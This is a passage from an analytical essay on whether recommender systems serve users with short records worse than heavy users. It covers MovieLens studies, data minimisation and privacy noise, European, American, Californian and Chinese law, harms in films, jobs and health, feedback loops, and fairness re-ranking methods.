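On MovieLens 1M, men got better recommendations than women even after an adjustment for how many films each person had rated, and differences between age groups also remained. An analysis notebook from Boise State University, where Ekstrand worked, used this adjustment to check whether women and older people got worse recommendations because they had rated fewer films. It averages each user's NDCG over several recommenders, then fits a curve that predicts this average from the number of ratings. Subtracting the prediction from each user's actual score removes the effect of record length, along with any advantage from having more test items.

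This fits the evidence that quality levels off after roughly ten interactions, so averaging 148 ratings rather than 186 should not make a group's recommendations noticeably worse.

A whole group can also be short of data. Men supply about three times as many MovieLens ratings as women, so the system has more evidence about tastes that are common among men. According to Ekstrand and colleagues, the 2018 study found that the availability of training data significantly affected the differences between groups. A woman with 200 ratings is data-rich, but the data may include few other people with tastes like hers.

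To test the effect of training data, Boratto and colleagues discarded about two thirds of men's ratings in MovieLens, so that men and women supplied the same number. With an item-based recommender, average NDCG fell from 0.140 to 0.134, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.038 to 0.030. About 28% of the users are women, so these figures imply that men's NDCG fell from about 0.151 to 0.142, while women's stayed at about 0.11. The extra data therefore helped men a little but did not noticeably harm women. Most of the gap remained, so it probably has other causes too.

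These results weaken the argument that a service can protect disadvantaged groups by giving light and heavy users equally good recommendations. Doing so on MovieLens would probably still leave women with worse recommendations than men. It is unknown whether the same is true of poorer users.

### Which users chose a short record

A company often knows more about why a user's record is short than researchers with a public dataset do. It can identify newcomers from their sign-up dates and people who refuse tracking from their privacy settings. But someone who clears their browser's cookies and never logs in may look like a new user on every visit, so a service that counts all such visitors as newcomers will include some people who are protecting their privacy.

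Newcomers supply little data because they have not had time to supply more, so they have not chosen this in any sense that counts against them. Xuan and colleagues still class them as inactive, as do most studies that sort people by activity.

It is harder to tell whether a long-standing light user lacks interest or opportunity. Someone may watch one film a month because they prefer hiking, because they work two jobs, or because they share a slow connection with four other people. Their viewing record would look the same in each case. Some people may also use the service little because its recommendations are bad, in which case the company is partly responsible for their short records.

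Refusing tracking looks more like a choice, but the company designs the options. One service may ask people to accept or reject all data collection, while another lets them share their viewing history but not their location. If someone rejects everything on the first service only to withhold their location, their lack of a viewing history is less of a choice than it would be on the second. People also seldom know how much worse their recommendations will be if they refuse. Some will share data they would rather have withheld because the company exaggerates the loss, and others will refuse tracking they would have accepted if the company had mentioned the loss.

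A company could estimate how common each reason is by asking a random sample of light users why they use the service so little, and letting them decline to answer. The survey would show whether most light users chose to have short records or only a small share did, though it would not identify which users in the whole group had chosen this. The company also would not have to demand an explanation from everyone who wants better recommendations.

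### What people lose by sharing less

Data minimisation is the legal principle that organisations should collect and use only the personal data they need. Experiments on it show roughly what people lose when they refuse to share most of their history. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) trained two recommenders on the complete film ratings of 70% of users. For each remaining user, they gave the recommenders only a few ratings. The table shows average NDCG when they chose these ratings at random.

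| Ratings the system sees | Share of data withheld | Similar-users method | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.681 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| 7 | 90% | 0.743 | 0.794 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.762 | 0.793 |
| All | 0% | 0.777 | 0.793 |

With matrix factorization, withholding nearly all the data made no difference to NDCG, though it raised the average error in predicted ratings. The recommendations may not have been very personal in the first place. When Biega and colleagues removed the baseline from the scores, withholding data did more harm. This suggests that much of the recommendations' quality came from the baseline, which ranks films in the same order for everyone.

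The refusers in this experiment also benefited from the data of people who shared everything, which is partly why one person can refuse with little loss in recommendation quality. If most users withheld their ratings, the system would have less evidence about which films are alike, and recommendations might get worse even for people who shared everything.

Average losses were small, but some users' recommendations got much worse, and the losses varied more among people with fewer ratings. With the similar-users method, however, six user characteristics, including the number of ratings, together explained at most about a tenth of the variation. The study excluded people with fewer than 45 ratings, so it does not show how withholding data affects people who start with very little.

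In Biega and colleagues' study, the users who lost the most from minimisation tended to have the smallest prediction errors with full data, which means that the system had been serving them well. This is unsurprising, because bad recommendations have less room to get worse. Biega and colleagues nonetheless suggest that minimisation does the most harm to users whom the system already serves badly.

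Heavy users can usually withhold a larger share of their data than light users without getting worse recommendations. In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, one recommender needed 15.5% of the MovieLens interactions to keep 98% of each person's original quality, while a generally more accurate one needed 60.8%. In both cases, people with long histories could drop a larger share. So someone with 400 interactions might delete half and notice no difference, while someone with six might lose useful recommendations by deleting three.

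However, the reduction in data depends on picking the right interactions to keep. The methods that cut the most data picked them by examining the full history and running the recommender hundreds or thousands of times per user. A company cannot do this for someone who refuses to let it collect the history.

Li, Sonboli and colleagues studied how minimisation affects the gap between men and women on MovieLens. Their simulated service started with a random 5% of the training data. In each round, it asked every user about 20 films and added the ones the user had watched. The table shows the gap in NDCG for the recommender LightGCN under four ways of choosing the films.

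| Films the system asks about | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly random | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Those with the highest and lowest predicted scores | 0.032 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Those with the highest predicted scores | 0.038 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| The most popular | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.085 |

The gap between men and women grew as the system collected more data, then stayed about the same after the fifth round. The results for age were similar. These figures suggest that collecting less data makes the gap smaller, although Li, Sonboli and colleagues conclude that data minimisation harms fairness. The methods of choosing films that improved average quality most also widened the gap most. A service that stopped after one round would treat men and women more equally, but would give nearly everyone worse recommendations. Li, Sonboli and colleagues also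 mention a 2025 audit by Bufi and colleagues, in which minimisation sometimes reduced differences between groups of users but often reduced accuracy too.

### Adding noise to protect privacy

Some companies protect privacy by adding random noise to data instead of collecting less of it. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that any result would be almost equally likely if one record were different. A record may be a single interaction or a person's whole history, and this choice affects which users lose the most recommendation quality.

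In the earlier worked example with very many users, Gita has 2 observations, Hugo has 200, the noise is 4 and the taste variance is 1. Suppose each person's device also adds noise before sending anything. It can hide single ratings by adding noise with a variance of 4 to each one, or hide whole records by sending only the person's average rating, with noise of the same variance added to that average. If V is the resulting variance of a person's average around their true taste, the error of the best estimate is V/(V + 1).

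| | Gita's error | Hugo's error |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Noise that hides single ratings | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Noise that hides whole records | 0.86 | 0.80 |

When the noise hides individual ratings, Gita's error rises more than Hugo's, because the noise mostly cancels out over his 200 ratings but not over her two. When it hides whole records, Hugo loses nearly all the benefit of his long history. The gap between them almost closes, but only because his recommendations become nearly as bad as hers. Someone who objects to levelling down could still accept this change for the sake of Hugo's privacy, but not as an improvement in fairness.

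Many systems instead collect the original data and add noise during training. People with rare tastes may then lose the most. Suppose a system counts how many people watched both of two films, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each count. Noise of that size hardly affects a count of 20,000, but it is half as large as a count of 20. Recommendations for fans of obscure films depend on small counts, whether those fans have rated 5 films or 500. Since data-poor users tend to prefer popular items, many might lose little from this noise.

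### The legal position of people who refuse

European data protection law gives people some control over how much data a company holds. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a specified purpose. Biega and colleagues note that improving the user's experience is generally too vague to count as one. They add that the "adequate" requirement can oblige a company to collect more data, especially when it has too little to serve an underrepresented group accurately. So a company could not justify bad recommendations for such a group merely by saying that it was minimising data.

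When a company relies on consent, people must be free to refuse. According to a GDPR recital, which guides how courts interpret the law, consent is not freely given if refusing brings a detriment. It is debatable whether somewhat worse film recommendations are serious enough to count as a detriment.

The EU's Digital Markets Act deals with the question more directly, but only for the very large companies it designates as gatekeepers, such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. These companies need a person's consent to combine their data across services. According to recitals 36 and 37, they should offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative to people who refuse consent. This alternative should not be of lower quality unless the difference results directly from not having the data.

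This is close to the limit suggested earlier on what people should lose by turning off tracking. A company could check compliance with a test based on the minimisation experiments. It would take people who consented to tracking, hide the data that refusers withhold, and measure how much worse the recommendations get. Suppose quality falls by 3% in this test, but refusers with similar habits get recommendations that are 20% worse. The lack of data would then explain only a small part of their loss, and the company would have to explain the rest.

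In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under this law. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between letting it combine their data for personalised advertising and paying for a version without adverts. The Commission found that users should also have had an equivalent option that used less of their data. The decision concerned advertising, but the law's requirement of an equivalent option is not limited to advertising.

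Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not use profiling. A chronological feed or a list of popular items would qualify. The article sets no minimum quality, so a platform can comply with an option that few people would want.

A platform must still make the option usable. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling and keep it. The apps had been switching people back to the profiled feed. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case over access to the feed without profiling, not the quality of its recommendations.

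Section 1798.125 of California's Civil Code, the privacy rule mentioned earlier, instead ties the permitted difference in service to the value of the person's data. One example in the state's regulations is a music service that costs $5 a month and also has a free version. Letting only paying customers stop the service from selling their data is discriminatory unless the $5 is reasonably related to the data's value.

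That test suits prices better than recommendations. A user's history may be worth $2 a month to a company, but that figure doesn't determine how much worse the person's recommendations are allowed to be after they delete it. A clearer test would be whether the missing data caused the loss, as in the European recital. The Californian rule also protects only people who have used a privacy right. Newcomers, occasional users and people with poor internet connections have no claim under it, although they may have had less choice about their short records than someone who deleted a long one.

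### When indirect discrimination law could apply

Data-poor users are not a protected group in law, but some of them belong to one. EU law forbids indirect discrimination unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU directives apply this rule to race and sex in employment and in much of the supply of goods and services. They apply it to age and disability only in employment and related areas such as vocational training. National laws may go further, but low income is often not a protected characteristic.

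An older person with bad film recommendations would therefore have no claim under these directives. A claim against a job service is more plausible. Suppose the service gives its least active members late notice of vacancies, and this group includes 24% of its older members and 11% of its younger ones, as in the usage figures above. Older members would then be about twice as likely to get late notice. They would first have to show that age discrimination law covers the service. If it does, the service would have to justify the practice.

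The evidence on what causes bad recommendations would then matter. The service could argue that the disadvantage was unavoidable if nobody could do better with such short records, but it would find it much harder to call its existing training setting necessary if a different one would help older members with few drawbacks.

American law has a similar concept, disparate impact, which can apply in areas such as jobs and housing. Ekstrand and colleagues explain that plaintiffs need not prove intent to discriminate, but showing a disproportionate effect on a protected group is only the first step in a case. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order did not repeal the statutes that let private individuals bring them.

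Plaintiffs may also struggle if the harm falls on people who belong to two groups at once. Ekstrand and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who described how Black women had difficulty proving discrimination when an employer promoted both Black men and white women. Studies of recommenders usually examine age and gender separately, so they could miss a service that works badly for older women in particular.

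Nobody can compare how a service treats different groups without some information about who belongs to them. Li, Sonboli and colleagues describe an audit of a health recommender that did not collect sensitive characteristics. Its recommendations remained accurate, but the auditors could not check whether it was fair to different groups. Instead of collecting such data about everyone, a service could ask volunteers for their age, income and any disability, and use the answers only for the audit. But volunteers may differ from other users, and people who guard their privacy would probably be the least likely to take part.

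## What worse recommendations cost people, and whether the gap grows

Suppose a film service gives light users an average NDCG of 0.20 and heavy users an average of 0.30. The lower score harms light users only if it makes them miss films they would have enjoyed or spend longer finding them. Poor recommendations might also drive light users away. The system would then collect even less data about them, and the gap could widen.

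### Whether a lower score is a loss

Offline tests assume, as Mancino and colleagues explain, that a system which is better at predicting hidden interactions also makes better recommendations. Data from the online shop OTTO gives this some support. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) compared offline scores with live results and found that recall, multiplied by a second offline metric, predicted units sold well. When improving one metric meant lowering the other, raising recall did more for sales. But a sale does not show that the customer was satisfied, and some customers would have bought the same thing without a recommendation.

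Satisfaction is harder to study because researchers usually have to ask people about it. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) reviews research on matching recommendations to a user's mix of interests. Of the studies it covers, 88% used offline tests, 8% asked users, and only one reported a live experiment.

Companies use live tests as well as offline scores to choose recommendation models. For *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users and 10 staff of a Chinese platform for restaurants, travel and other local services in April and May 2021. The staff said that they use offline tests only to select new models for a live test, and that the company then decides which model to adopt based on clicks and purchases in the live test.

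The same drop in a score can also matter to one person and not to another. Some users in these interviews compare more than 30 options before choosing, and others look at five at most. In the earlier example, Farah's NDCG fell from 0.56 to 0.23 when the two good films on her list of ten moved from first and fourth place to ninth and tenth. She loses a few seconds if she reads the whole list, but she misses both films if she stops after five.

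Developers can also train a recommender directly on satisfaction. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video platform that trained its system on users' questionnaire answers. Reported satisfaction and watch time both rose in a seven-day live test, but we cannot tell from this result how much satisfaction a person loses when NDCG falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

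### Films, jobs, news and health

A missed recommendation does little harm if the person would probably have found the item anyway or can easily replace it, as is usually true of films and shopping. A light user with a poor list of films can search for a title, ask a friend or choose from popular films, which data-poor users tend to like. A shopper who needs a kettle can search for one. The harm is greater for a light user with unusual tastes who does not know what to search for. Small losses can also add up. A person who spends ten extra minutes choosing a film every evening loses about 60 hours a year.

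Search is less useful to job-seekers because they can search only for kinds of job they have thought of. A nurse who would do well in medical sales may never search for those jobs. A list of popular vacancies is also a poor substitute, because it ignores people's qualifications and the jobs on it attract the most applicants. Vacancies also close, while a film is usually still available a week later.

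Professional contacts are even harder to find by searching, since people rarely know the names of strangers who could help them. Members of a professional network also lose out if they are missing from other people's recommendation lists. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues note in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) that exposure on such lists can affect who hears about job opportunities. Members cannot see these lists, so they cannot tell if they are missing from them.

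A service can recommend news fairly well without knowing much about the reader, because many important stories concern everyone and an editor can put them on the front page. A reader with a short reading history may still miss specialist or local stories, probably without noticing.

In health, the greatest danger is false information, and more accurate predictions may not reduce it. If someone tends to click on videos about fake cures, a system that predicts those clicks more accurately will get a higher NDCG and do more harm. Data-rich users could then be worse off than data-poor ones. Much general health advice, such as on vaccination, is the same for most people, so a service can show good information to users it has no data on.

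### What users say

Many of the users whom Chen and colleagues interviewed tolerated inaccurate recommendations. One was satisfied as long as they found something good before running out of patience. Another did not care how the system worked because the results could not affect any "major interests". These answers make sense for a service that mostly helps people choose meals, but we can learn little from them about job sites.

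Several of the platform's staff said that fairness between users means giving everyone information of the same quality. One argued that it is unfair to show low-quality information to a user who is bad at screening it out. The users also wanted equal treatment, but they mostly complained about prices, perhaps because prices are easier to compare with a friend's than recommendations are. If two people get different recommendations, they can't tell whether the system serves one of them worse or they just like different food.

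The interviews do not show whether light users are less satisfied than heavy ones. All 20 users were aged 20 to 40, and the researchers recruited some of them through chat groups about such platforms, which means many were probably regular customers.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) came closer to asking about the gap itself in a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*. On 7 May 2025, they questioned 100 Americans recruited through Prolific, a site that pays research participants. They asked whether recommendations are equally accurate for different types of users, and whether social media and streaming companies should try to make their platforms fairer. The paper prints both questions but reports no answers. Those answers would not have settled what people think of the gap between data-rich and data-poor users, because the examples of user types were gender, ethnicity and age.

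Many people in the survey had tried to improve their recommendations. Of the 100 participants, 68 had deliberately interacted with something to get the platform to recommend it to them, and 62 had avoided something to see less of it. People who rarely use a service have fewer chances to correct it this way.

### How the gap could grow

The argument for a growing gap has four steps:

1. A person with a short record gets poor recommendations.
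2. They use the service less as a result.
3. The system collects less data about them.
4. Their recommendations get worse.

The last step is doubtful for an individual. If Eve, who has played one film, stays away for a month, the system still has that film on record. Her recommendations get worse only if her tastes change or the company discards old data. The Tmall study, for example, used two months of click logs, so anyone who clicked on nothing in that time would have had no record. Otherwise, poor recommendations delay improvement in Eve's list but don't make it worse. She still falls further behind people who use the service more, at least until extra data stops improving their lists.

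The argument is stronger for groups of people who share a taste. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues set out a model of this in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). Suppose group k has λ_k users and an average error of R_k. A share ν(R_k) of them stay for another month, and this share falls as the error rises. If b_k new people join, the group's expected size next month is

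λ_k × ν(R_k) + b_k

A model trained to minimise average error will fit the larger group better. More of that group's members then keep using the service, which gives the group even more influence on the next model. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this process can make an initially fair model unfair.

The gap does not always keep growing, as an invented example shows. Group A has 600 users whose ideal setting for a shared model is 0, and group B has 400 whose ideal is 1. A user's error is the squared distance between the model and their ideal. Setting the model to 0.4 minimizes the average error, giving each user in A an error of 0.16 and each user in B an error of 0.36. Each month, 100 new people join each group and the company retrains the model. The table shows group A's share of all users under two assumptions about who leaves.

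| Share of a group leaving each month | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the group's error | 60% | 70% | 82% | 91% |
| 10%, plus a fifth of the group's error | 60% | 58% | 56% | 54% |

The error for group B rises from 0.36 to 0.84 within a year under the first assumption, but falls to 0.29 under the second. The models, newcomers and starting sizes are the same, so the outcome depends on how strongly poor service makes people leave.

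The model fits some recommenders better than others. It assumes that everyone shares one set of predictions, whereas recommenders personalise them. It also assumes that light and heavy users want different things. If they want much the same things, the rest lose little when some light users leave.

A group's recommendations could also get worse abruptly when a few members leave. Fedorova and colleagues model a system that keeps only the strongest patterns in its table of ratings. In one of their examples, two popular items have 100 fans each, two niche items have 10 fans each, and nobody likes more than one item. The strength of each item's pattern is the square root of its number of fans. If the system discards patterns with a strength of √15 or less, it learns nothing about the niche tastes and recommends popular items to everyone. It would keep the pattern for a niche item with 20 fans,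 but if six of them left, it would discard that pattern and the other 14 would lose their good recommendations.

Other users can prevent this. In the same example, if half of the mainstream users rate one niche item at about 0.8 or more, on a scale where a real fan's rating is 1, the system recommends it to its fans again. In the 2025 survey, 32 of the 100 participants had already done something similar, deliberately interacting with content or avoiding it to influence what other people saw.

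### Fairness rules over time

A system can meet a fairness rule in every list it produces while the gap between groups grows. Akpinar and colleagues simulated a professional network over 2,500 time steps, with 1,000 members, about 65% in one demographic group and 35% in another. The system repeatedly showed members a list of 20 people they might know. Members were more likely to connect with someone if they already had many connections, had contacts in common with that person, or were similar to them.

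The researchers ran the simulation without a fairness rule and then with each of two rules. One rule gave both groups the same average exposure on each list, with higher places counting for more. The other gave them the same average expected benefit, measured by the chance that appearing on the list would lead to a connection. The groups' average network sizes still diverged in the long run, which left most of the minority group at a disadvantage.

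One possible reason is that both rules govern who appears on the lists, but not how often members receive them. Under the simulation's formula, a member with 10 connections waits an average of 833 steps for a list, compared with 200 steps for a member with 200 connections. Well-connected members therefore get more chances to add connections under either rule.

Akpinar and colleagues built this advantage into the simulation, so the results do not show how fast real networks diverge. But they do show that a company could check each day's lists for fairness, find nothing wrong, and miss a growing difference in what members get from the service. The groups were demographic, but the same mechanism could work against any members who start with few connections.

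### The ordinary way out of cold start

Newcomers' recommendations usually improve as the service collects more data about them. Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov found that quality levelled off after 4 to 12 interactions, so a newcomer who watches a film every night may get past the worst recommendations within two weeks. Someone who watches one every other month would need 20 months to reach ten films.

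Newcomers can catch up by adding interactions only if they stay. Suppose each visit adds one interaction, and 5% of newcomers leave after each visit. About 60% of them then reach ten interactions. If poor early recommendations raise the share leaving to 20%, only about 13% reach ten. Those who remain catch up in both cases, so a study that follows only them would find the gap closing even if most newcomers had left.

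There is little good evidence about which of these cases is more realistic. In the week-long test on the short-video platform, people spent more time in the app after the recommendations improved. This supports the idea that poor recommendations reduce use, but a week is too short to show who leaves for good. Some of the Chinese platform's staff believed that repetitive recommendations and unfair treatment drive users away, but the interviews include no figures on how many leave.

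Existing data on activity and recommendation quality also cannot show whether bad recommendations make people use a service less. The 2021 study of demographic differences found that how much people used a service was the strongest predictor of recommendation quality. This could be because bad recommendations made people use the service less, or because some people used it more for unrelated reasons and the system learned more about them. To distinguish between these explanations, a company could improve recommendations for a random half of its newcomers and count how many in each half were still using the service six months later.

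### The costs of a long record

Data-rich users get better recommendations but are also more exposed to profiling. The users Chen and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much this matters. Some did not mind the platform making inferences about them, and one reasoned that the inferences were not real anyway. Others felt insecure or said profiling was beyond their control. A third group accepted it as long as the platform did not label them openly. For someone who dislikes profiling, a short record has the benefit of limiting it, which NDCG does not measure.

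Long records can also make recommendations repetitive. Several users complained that after a long time in one place, they kept seeing similar and familiar options. One said that personalisation "only leads me to eat what I have eaten". Offline tests can hide this problem. If a customer orders the same noodles every Friday, a system scores a hit by recommending them, although the customer did not need the suggestion. Some of data-rich users' measured advantage may therefore be worth little to them.

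Light users may have the opposite problem of too much novelty. In *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026) define exploration saturation as the point where more novel or varied recommendations stop benefiting a user. They ran four recommenders on film and music data, sorted the lists by variety, and checked how often each list contained the item the user chose next. On MovieLens 1M, users with short histories tended to reach saturation at lower levels of variety than users with long ones. If this is right, light users may suffer most of the harm when a service promotes obscure items. Their preference for popular items would also suggest this.

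Ayiku and colleagues did not ask anyone whether they were tired of novelty, and they relied on existing differences in novelty between the lists rather than varying it experimentally. Their method may also exaggerate the result, because it counts a user as saturated at the first level of variety where the hit rate fails to rise. Suppose that moving up a level raises everyone's hit rate from 5% to 10%, so that nobody is saturated. A user with 40 recorded choices at each level will show an increase about 74% of the time. A user with one choice at each level will show an increase only if the choice at the lower level is a miss and the one at the higher level is a hit, which happens 9.5% of the time. Light users would thus appear to tire of novelty sooner even if they responded to it exactly as heavy users do.

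Loyal customers may also pay higher prices. If a company can predict that someone will order anyway, it has less reason to offer them a discount. Several of the Chinese users suspected the platform of "ripping off familiar customers", though they could not prove it. One had never seen it on this platform but thought it was common knowledge that platforms use data to set different prices.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. The country's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, specifically forbid basing such price differences on a consumer's preferences or buying habits.

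If a platform gives regular customers better recommendations but charges them three yuan more per meal, recommendation quality alone does not show which users it treats better. Someone who objects to inequality between users should then compare everything each group gets from the service and what it pays.

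## Whether developers can help data-poor users without harming others

Developers can try to help data-poor users by rearranging finished recommendation lists, changing how they train the system, using data from similar heavy users, or collecting more information. In published tests, rearranging lists narrowed the quality gap mainly by making data-rich users' recommendations worse, and in one case it made both groups' recommendations worse. Better models and a few questions at sign-up can help data-poor users without harming others, although a better model may help data-rich users even more.

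### Re-ranking finished lists

Re-ranking changes a finished list without retraining the model. Li and colleagues take a longer list for each user from an ordinary recommender and choose K items from it, with K set to ten. Let S_ij be the recommender's score for item j and user i, and let W_ij be 1 if the item makes the final list and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to

maximise Σ_i Σ_j W_ij S_ij

subject to two conditions:

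UGF(Z₁, Z₂, W) < ε, and Σ_j W_ij = K for every user i

Without the first condition, each user would get their ten highest-scoring items. That condition keeps the difference in average quality between the two groups below a limit, ε, which forces some lists to include lower-scoring items. Finding the best solution can take too long when there are many users, so Li and colleagues use a solver that takes shortcuts and may miss it.

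The table gives F1 at 10, in percent, for the recommender BiasedMF before and after re-ranking.

| Data | Data-poor users | Data-rich users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 12.77 → 14.68 | 30.68 → 19.18 | 14.27 → 15.06 |
| Grocery | 13.86 → 15.65 | 36.48 → 21.37 | 15.78 → 16.13 |
| Health | 12.13 → 14.10 | 33.06 → 19.30 | 13.92 → 14.54 |

On the beauty data, data-rich users lost 11.5 points and data-poor users gained 1.9, so about 86% of the narrowing in the gap between them came from data-rich users' losses. The overall average still rose because there are far more data-poor users. Across all 12 combinations of recommender and dataset, losses to data-rich users accounted for 82% to 91% of the narrowing. The average rose in ten combinations and stayed the same in two.

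The sizes of the groups help to explain this. The beauty data has 22,363 users, so the top 5% are about 1,100 people and everyone else about 21,200. If two users have the same number of test items, removing a hit from the data-rich user's list narrows the gap 19 times as much as adding one to the data-poor user's list. The solver maximises the total of the predicted scores, which doesn't depend on who gets the hits. Worsening a few data-rich users' lists is therefore usually the way to meet the limit with the smallest loss in that total.

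The choice of F1 makes this worse. If every data-poor user had one test item, even perfect lists would give them an average F1 of only 18.2%, as explained earlier. Equal F1 would then require the average for data-rich users to be no higher than that.

A stricter limit increased both the gains and the losses. When Li and colleagues set ε to zero for one recommender on the grocery data, the groups' F1 scores became almost equal. In some tests, the group that began ahead ended up behind on another measure. When users were grouped by their most expensive purchase, for example, re-ranking the NeuMF recommender's lists on the beauty data cut big spenders' NDCG from 46.9% to 34.9% and raised everyone else's from 34.4% to 35.3%.

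In these results, data-poor users gained something at the expense of data-rich users, so strictly speaking this is not levelling down. But a real service might not be able to reproduce the gain.

### Whether the re-ranker knew the answers

The solver needs each list's F1 to check the limit on the gap, and F1 can't be calculated without data on which items are hits. Researchers have this data in an offline test because they hid the test items themselves. A working service doesn't have it, because its users haven't yet made the choices that determine which items are hits.

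Suppose a light user's only test item ranks 11th. Swapping it with the item in tenth place barely lowers the predicted score and raises the user's F1 from 0 to 18.2%. A solver has reason to make this swap only if its input identifies the test item.

*Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues, 2022), which repeats and extends this work, lists the method of Li and colleagues among those that assume access to this information. The published results support this. Li and colleagues report 36 gaps in F1 after re-ranking, across three ways of grouping users, four recommenders and three datasets. To two decimal places, 23 of these gaps end in a zero, including 1.00, 2.00 and 5.00 points. We would expect about four to do so by chance, and only four of the 36 gaps in NDCG do. Round numbers are likely if the researchers chose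 a round limit for F1 on the test items and the solver stopped as soon as it met that limit. If the solver had worked from other data, the gaps on the test items would have been round only by chance.

The re-ranker therefore almost certainly used the answers, so the improvement for data-poor users shows little about what a service could achieve. A service could more easily reproduce the losses for data-rich users, because it can make a list worse without knowing the answers.

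A re-ranker that uses only the original recommender's predictions cannot be expected to help anyone. Each data-poor user's list already contains the ten items with the highest predicted scores, so replacing any of them lowers the list's estimated quality. The re-ranker can narrow the estimated gap only by putting lower-scored items on data-rich users' lists, which is levelling down. To help data-poor users, it needs information that the original scores leave out.

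### Re-ranking without the answers

Rahmani and colleagues ran the method without access to the test items and estimated each item's relevance from the training data. They tested six recommenders on eight datasets and grouped users in two ways. The first grouping was by activity, with the most active 5% as the data-rich group. The table shows NDCG at 10, in percent, on data from the review site Epinions. The first row shows the results for a plain list of the most popular items.

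| Recommender | Data-poor users | Data-rich users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular items | 2.88 → 2.98 | 5.66 → 3.74 | 3.02 → 3.01 |
| BPR | 2.83 → 3.12 | 5.50 → 3.84 | 2.97 → 3.16 |
| PF | 2.98 → 3.56 | 7.51 → 5.04 | 3.21 → 3.64 |
| WMF | 2.17 → 2.46 | 5.77 → 4.17 | 2.35 → 2.55 |
| NeuMF | 4.29 → 4.85 | 8.65 → 5.48 | 4.51 → 4.88 |
| VAECF | 4.25 → 4.59 | 8.01 → 4.88 | 4.44 → 4.61 |

Data-poor users gained with every recommender, but data-rich users' losses again accounted for most of the narrowing of the gap, from 81% with PF to 95% with the popular items. The gains are somewhat surprising if the re-ranker knew nothing about the test items. Perhaps the relevance estimates contained information that the original scores lacked. The original recommenders may also have been easy to improve, since Rahmani and colleagues ran them with default settings instead of tuning them for each dataset.

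The first row also casts doubt on the gap itself. A list of popular items is essentially the same for everyone, so the system does not use its greater knowledge of data-rich users to serve them better, yet their NDCG was almost twice as high. The difference must come from the test or from the users' choices, and the number of test items could explain it, as calculated earlier. Re-ranking the popular items cut data-rich users' NDCG by a third and slightly lowered average quality, to correct a gap that may not have involved any difference in service.

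Averaged over all the experiments, re-ranking narrowed the gap by 42% and raised overall NDCG by 4.4%. It narrowed the gap least on two Amazon datasets, toys and office products, where users had only about 15 interactions each, and it generally worked better on datasets with more interactions per user. Li and colleagues had also used Amazon data, with even fewer interactions per user, and cut the gap in F1 by about three quarters in most of their main tests. Their products and recommenders were different, but access to the test items probably explains much of the difference in results.

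The second grouping treated the 20% of users with the most popular items in their histories as advantaged. Under this grouping, re-ranking lowered average NDCG on the Last.fm music data for five of the six recommenders. With VAECF, NDCG fell from 8.08% to 5.44% for the advantaged group and rose from 4.98% to 5.34% for everyone else. Losses in a group of 20% count four times as much in the average as the same losses in a group of 5%. The claim that re-ranking improves overall quality therefore depends partly on how small researchers make the advantaged group.

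With BPR, the result was a clear case of levelling down, in which the gap narrows but both groups are worse off. NDCG fell from 4.55% to 4.33% for the advantaged group and from 2.49% to 2.46% for everyone else, which narrowed the gap by 9%.

Re-ranking can also fail to narrow the gap. Boratto and colleagues applied Li and colleagues' method to men and women and to two age groups, using four recommenders. Average quality hardly changed. The gap between men and women narrowed in every test, but on Last.fm data the gap between age groups widened with all four recommenders. With one of them, it grew from 0.033 to 0.044 in NDCG. That dataset has only 268 users, so the widening may be partly due to chance. It also suggests that the re-ranker did not have full access to the test items in this study, because a solver with that access would not normally widen the gap it had to limit.

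### Training for the worst-off group

Han and colleagues object that re-ranking comes too late. By then, the system has already learned more from data-rich users than from data-poor ones. One alternative is worst-case training, which Hashimoto and colleagues propose alongside their model of how gaps grow. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all users. Worst-case training minimises the error of whichever group has the highest:

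minimise max(E_p, E_r)

where E_p and E_r are the average errors of data-poor and data-rich users. In practice, the system can repeatedly measure each group's error and give more weight to the group that is doing worse.

In the earlier example with groups A and B, ordinary training set the shared model to 0.4, with errors of 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B. Worst-case training would set it to 0.5, halfway between the two groups' ideals, which gives both an error of 0.25. Group B's error falls by 0.11, group A's rises by 0.09, and the average rises from 0.24 to 0.25. Someone who gives priority to the worse-off could accept this, and it isn't levelling down, because group B benefits.

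The method works less well when one group is simply harder to predict. In the estimation example with Gita and Hugo, the lowest possible errors were 0.67 for her and 0.02 for him. Suppose a developer can choose between two settings:

| | Gita's error | Hugo's error |
|---|---|---|
| First setting | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Second setting | 0.68 | 0.03 |

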